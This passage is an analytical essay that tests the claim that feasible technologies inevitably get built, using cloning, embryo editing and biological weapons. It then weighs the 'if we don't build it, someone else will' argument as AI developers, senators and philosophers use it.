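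Gabor's law leaves out who will do what can be done, and the nuclear figure shows why this matters. The bomb exists, so the law is true of the world as a whole. But it is false of most of the governments that considered building a bomb, because they did not build one, and a world with nine nuclear powers is very different from one with more than thirty.

Other cases have several possible explanations. Verfassungsblog attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries could explain much of it. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish, but he also sees a bias in the opposite direction, because abandoned weapons plans are less well known than the weapons governments built, and records of them may not survive. Later readers may also assume that a project was unworkable just because nobody finished it.

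Like the list of double inventions, these collections can't give a rate, because the researchers looked for restraint just as Ogburn and Thomas looked for coincidence. A fair test would take a list of feasible and desirable technologies drawn up in, say, 1950, and count how many of them people have built since. Without such a test, it helps to look closely at cases where people have tried hard to hold back.

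### Cloned people and edited embryos

Scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Other laboratories later cloned cattle, dogs and horses, and a Shanghai team reported cloning macaque monkeys in 2018. Britain banned the cloning of babies in 2001 and many other countries have similar laws, but the only worldwide statement, a United Nations declaration of 2005, is not binding. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl in 2002 but never produced any evidence. As of 2026, there is still no confirmed human clone.

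Human cloning is probably the best counterexample to the forecast so far, but it has weaknesses. Nobody has shown that it can produce a healthy baby, so a defender of the forecast can say that it can't yet be done. Cloning animals still involves many failed pregnancies, which would deter most doctors and parents even if no law prohibited human cloning. Demand is also small, since infertile couples have other ways to have children. People have therefore not had to resist a very strong temptation.

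Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit, has been done in humans. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen points. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. A third edited child was born in 2019. Scientists around the world condemned the work, partly because there were safer ways to protect the children from infection. At the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

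One determined researcher was enough to make the forecast true. This fits the believers' arithmetic, because although nearly every geneticist accepted the norm, a few people still had a probability p of breaking it that was well above zero. But in 2026, eight years after the announcement, those three children are still the only publicly confirmed cases. Grace observes that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive, and that they hold back without any explicit agreement. If so, their choices are correlated, which the simple formula does not account for.

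That restraint may be weakening. In 2025 the American companies Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced research towards safe embryo editing, and investors put about $30 million into Preventive. Since 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The companies might still persuade Congress to lift the ban, or find a more permissive country.

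### Biological weapons

Governments have gone further towards formally renouncing biological weapons than any other technology. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, and almost every country has joined it.

The Soviet Union was among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, and then secretly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, helped develop weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected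 to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. AI Impacts cites the programme as the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical.

A ban without inspections did not stop a government that wanted the weapons and expected to avoid being caught. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were hiding their own programme, which gave them a reason to continue. The convention still has no inspectorate in 2026. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The US State Department has continued to accuse Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, which both countries deny.

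Still, the Soviet Union never used its huge biological arsenal in a war, and no state is known to have carried out a large biological attack since Japan's in China during the Second World War. The United States did give up its weapons. The forecast is right about making biological weapons but has so far been wrong about using them on a large scale. The treaty is one reason, but germs are also hard to control on a battlefield, and nuclear powers have other ways to deter an enemy.

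### What a delay is worth

A believer can answer that all of these are only delays. Electric cars came back, researchers did eventually run a covid challenge trial, and someone may clone a child in 2050. Nothing that has happened so far can refute this reply. But a forecast with no date does little to help someone decide what to do now, and people who give this reply often also suggest that a temporary delay is worthless. Grace calls it a bad mental habit to treat a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

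The earlier example shows roughly how large the mistake is. With twenty actors at 2% a year each, the chance that someone has built the thing reaches one half in less than two years. Under the shared rule, that takes about 35 years. If the thing would kill a thousand people a year, delaying it by 33 years saves about 33,000 lives, even if it is eventually built and kills a thousand people every year after that.

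People can also learn during a delay. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, summarises a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but by the time the harms are clear, control has become costly and difficult. A delay can ease the dilemma if researchers use it to identify the harms before companies and their customers depend on the technology.

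Some delays also make a permanent refusal more likely. AI Impacts notes that technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them, and that opposition to nuclear power slowed this process by reducing the number of plants built. New plants were then too expensive to compete in many places. A substitute can also arrive during a delay. One reason to clone human embryos was to obtain stem cells that matched a patient, but that reason became much weaker after 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto showed how to make similar cells from ordinary tissue.

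The same reasoning counts against holding back useful technology. Grace reports that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine might have failed or saved only some of these people. But if it had worked, each year of delay would have meant deaths that later approval could not undo.

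## "If we don't build it, someone else will" in AI

People arguing about AI often rely on the idea behind Gabor's law but seldom mention Gabor. TechRadar did quote him in August 2026, but for the line about inventing the future.

Writers who trace the idea to an earlier thinker are more likely to name John von Neumann than Gabor. Skidelsky (2024), in *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, treats von Neumann as a forerunner of today's AI developers. He quotes him giving the strongest form of the command reading, that it would be unethical for scientists "not to advance what they know is feasible", however terrible the consequences. But Skidelsky took the line from Benjamín Labatut's novel *The MANIAC*, so it is weak evidence of von Neumann's own words. Days later Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, gave the forecast reading without crediting anyone, calling it "the consensus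 view today" that the march of the machines is unstoppable. He thinks people who see technology as a necessity lose the power to choose which technology suits them.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace an early published version of this argument to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author. In 1983 Vinge declared that a technological "singularity", a point where machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, was certain to come, although he couldn't say how. Ten years later he added that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. This improves on Gabor's saying by giving a reason the technology will be built, but that reason is rivalry, and rivals sometimes make agreements.

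### The steps of the argument

The replaceability argument uses the forecast to justify building AI. In full, it goes like this:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. Our refusal would therefore change little.
3. We would build it more safely than whoever took our place.
4. So we should build it.

Gabor's law implies only that someone will eventually build advanced AI. It would still be true if nobody did so until 2090, and a refusal that delayed it until then would change a great deal. To conclude that refusing changes little, a developer must also show that someone else would build a similar system at about the same time. The safety claim compares particular organisations, so a general saying about technology cannot support it. The argument also needs the moral premise that it is right to do something dangerous if someone else would otherwise do it worse.

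The claim that refusing to build AI makes no difference, because someone else will build it, is in some tension with the claim that careful developers should build it to make it safer. If it matters that much who builds AI, a developer's choice makes a large difference. Defenders can consistently answer that refusing affects how safely AI arrives but not whether it arrives. But a company that justifies its existence by the difference it makes can't then excuse harm done by its own systems by saying the harm would have happened anyway.

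### Developers who have used it

Sam Altman made most of the argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and answered "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it seems like it would be good for someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. In the email, Altman gave no reason for his forecast and didn't explain why the new group would be safer than Google. He did promise to support regulation, so he evidently thought governments could influence AI's development.

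When Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He had also stopped quoting Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark when people asked why he worked on something dangerous. Heisenberg offered the same excuse for the discoverers of fission. It is partly plausible in Hinton's case, because several researchers independently found versions of the training method he helped to popularise. But for years few others believed in neural networks, and without him the field might have taken considerably longer to develop.

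Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives this argument as its reason for building frontier models, the most capable ones. The constitution it published in January 2026 for its AI, Claude, calls the company's position a calculated bet that if "powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. This is more careful than Altman's email because it treats the forecast as a condition. Anyone judging the bet still has to decide whether powerful AI is coming regardless, and Anthropic's own work is one of the things that could make that true.

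*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman's is about a thousand words long and states its claims flatly, while Amodei's is about ten thousand words long and has many hedges. Barkett finds that both present artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, as historically inevitable, which is the forecast, and the author's firm as indispensable to a good outcome, which is the safety claim.

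Barkett argues that competitors have good reason to sound different, so the resemblance probably comes from the position both firms are in. Two essays are a small sample, and two people can also agree because the evidence persuaded them both. But a firm raising billions of dollars benefits if investors think its product is inevitable, which is a reason to ask for better evidence than its chief executive's word.

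### "China will"

When politicians make this argument, the "someone else" is usually China. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

The argument is easier to test when the rival is named, because "China will build it even if we stop" is a claim about one government, which can negotiate and sign agreements.

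Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how such claims affected legislators. She analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then coded passages of one to six lines by theme. She counts ten witnesses from the technology industry, but gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another. She found three recurring beliefs: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American AI serves American values and power.

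William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. Leach thinks the belief that AI can't be stopped made the senators' work easier, because it meant they didn't have to write a law to stop it.

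Dally's point is right about already published software but much weaker for future frontier models, which developers train on enormous numbers of chips, many of them from Nvidia. Leach also includes Altman among the believers in inevitability, although she concedes that he never said so at the hearing. His 2015 email suggests she read him correctly. She gives representative quotations instead of counts, so her study shows that senators repeated the idea, but not how often or whether they got it from the witnesses.

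She also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Its witnesses called AI unstoppable and then warned that heavy regulation would stifle it. They could reply that AI is unstoppable worldwide but easy to drive out of one country, which is what "China will" means. But another witness, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia, warned the senators against copying China's regulations, which he thought too heavy. If China regulates AI more strictly than America, it is a poor example of a rival that will never accept limits.

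### Whether refusing changes little

An estimate from December 2026 supports the claim that one developer's refusal would change little. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models. That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the leading closed developer disappeared, others would apparently reach its present level soon.

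The other estimate is of the effect of an actual delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled how long this would postpone dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate was two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model, and a complete withdrawal might achieve more, since Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research during the delay. Even so, the estimated benefit is small for a sacrifice by a leading company.

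Raschka's gap shows how soon a follower arrives after a leader, but the argument depends on when the follower would have arrived without one. Followers can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train on its models' answers. They also learn from the leader that the technology is possible and worth paying for. Without a leader to copy, followers could take much longer than three months.

A joint pause can also change the odds far more than a pause by one firm. If all the leading American developers stopped for a year, Raschka's figure suggests that Moonshot would catch up after about three months, provided it kept progressing at the same pace without them. So although the figure makes a lone refusal look useless, it is also a reason to seek an agreement that includes China.

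Joining a race can speed it up, too. OpenAI began as a response to Google, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google to rush out a rival. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each founder could say that others were going ahead anyway, and each new company gave the next founder more reason to say so.

The historian G. Pascal Zachary describes an older case in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by Gabor's friend Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs. The warning helped to start the Manhattan Project, whose purpose was to beat Germany to the bomb. Germany never mounted a sustained effort, but Roosevelt couldn't have known that in 1939,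 and preparing for the worst was reasonable. When it became clear in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to beat, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed and the work continued.

Fisher and Severini go further and argue that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. Governments and companies that expect AGI in any case feel pressure to get there first. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They also doubted that anyone could be confident AGI was coming. That part of their paper looks dated after AI's progress since January 2025, but their point about competition doesn't depend on it. However, a single developer's doubts won't stop the others if they already believe AGI is coming.

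### George the chemist

Bernard Williams invented a case in 1973 that tests whether the moral conclusion follows if the developers are right about the facts. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would pursue the work more zealously.

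If only results count, George should take the job, because his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, beyond our responsibility for other people's. Telling George to drop his deepest commitments because another man lacks them treats him as a channel for other people's projects. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

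The usual reply is that integrity looks rather self-indulgent to the people the weapons might kill, who would much prefer a reluctant chemist in the laboratory to an enthusiastic one. Someone who thinks Anthropic is right to build frontier models can make the same argument to a researcher who wants to avoid complicity.

The analogy fails in an important way. George would do less harm than his replacement because he would work slowly, but a developer that wants to influence the frontier has to stay there, which means working about as fast as the competitors it worries about. It can make up for this with safety research or better safeguards on what it releases. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is some evidence for the safety claim, since a company that had never built frontier models would have had nothing to delay. Still, a developer has to keep working to maintain its advantage, whereas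 George's came automatically with his reluctance.

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. In the second, each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone this time, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that very small harms count, because otherwise a group could do something terrible without any member doing wrong.

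The same reasoning applies to the AI Futures Project's figure of two to three days. If a technology would kill a thousand people a year, delaying it by that much would save between five and eight lives. That is a real benefit, which may or may not outweigh the drawbacks of the delay.

The bean example doesn't settle the question of replacement. If another bandit is waiting to replace anyone who stays at home, the village loses the same number of beans either way. Glover, who gave more weight to consequences than Williams did, accepted that the direct results can be the same in such cases. The case against taking part then has to rest largely on side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others. An unknown chemist who refuses alone may set no example, but leading AI researchers are better placed to do so because newspapers report their resignations and colleagues notice.

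Those researchers are also hard to replace. Altman told Musk in 2015 that they could probably recruit many of the top fifty or so people in the field, and he would have had little reason to mention this if the next fifty were as good. Companies that now compete fiercely for a few scientists can't easily tell those scientists that refusing would make no difference.

### Attempts at a joint limit

A ban or treaty addresses the forecast directly by trying to stop other developers too. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who later testified at the hearings Leach studied. No leading developer paused. Skidelsky objects that such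 proposals only make time for safety mechanisms while work towards a superintelligence continues. This objection applies to the letter, but not to what some legislators have proposed since.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Reason magazine objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. That month Casar urged the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. As of early December, the bill has not become law.

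Sanders is an interesting sponsor because Technology and Society uses him as an example of determinism. In an October 2025 video, he described AI as an outside force acting on American workers, and his remedies, including a 32-hour week, were ways of adapting to it. Less than a year later, he was trying to outlaw the most advanced forms of AI. People can evidently talk about a technology as if it had a will of its own and still think Congress could stop it.

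A US ban would not address Vance's worry about China, and the American and Chinese governments have only begun to discuss limits. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

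The talks make it harder to claim that China will never discuss limits. But everything the two sides have described concerns how people use and supervise AI, so both governments could keep all of these promises while their companies trained the most powerful systems they could.
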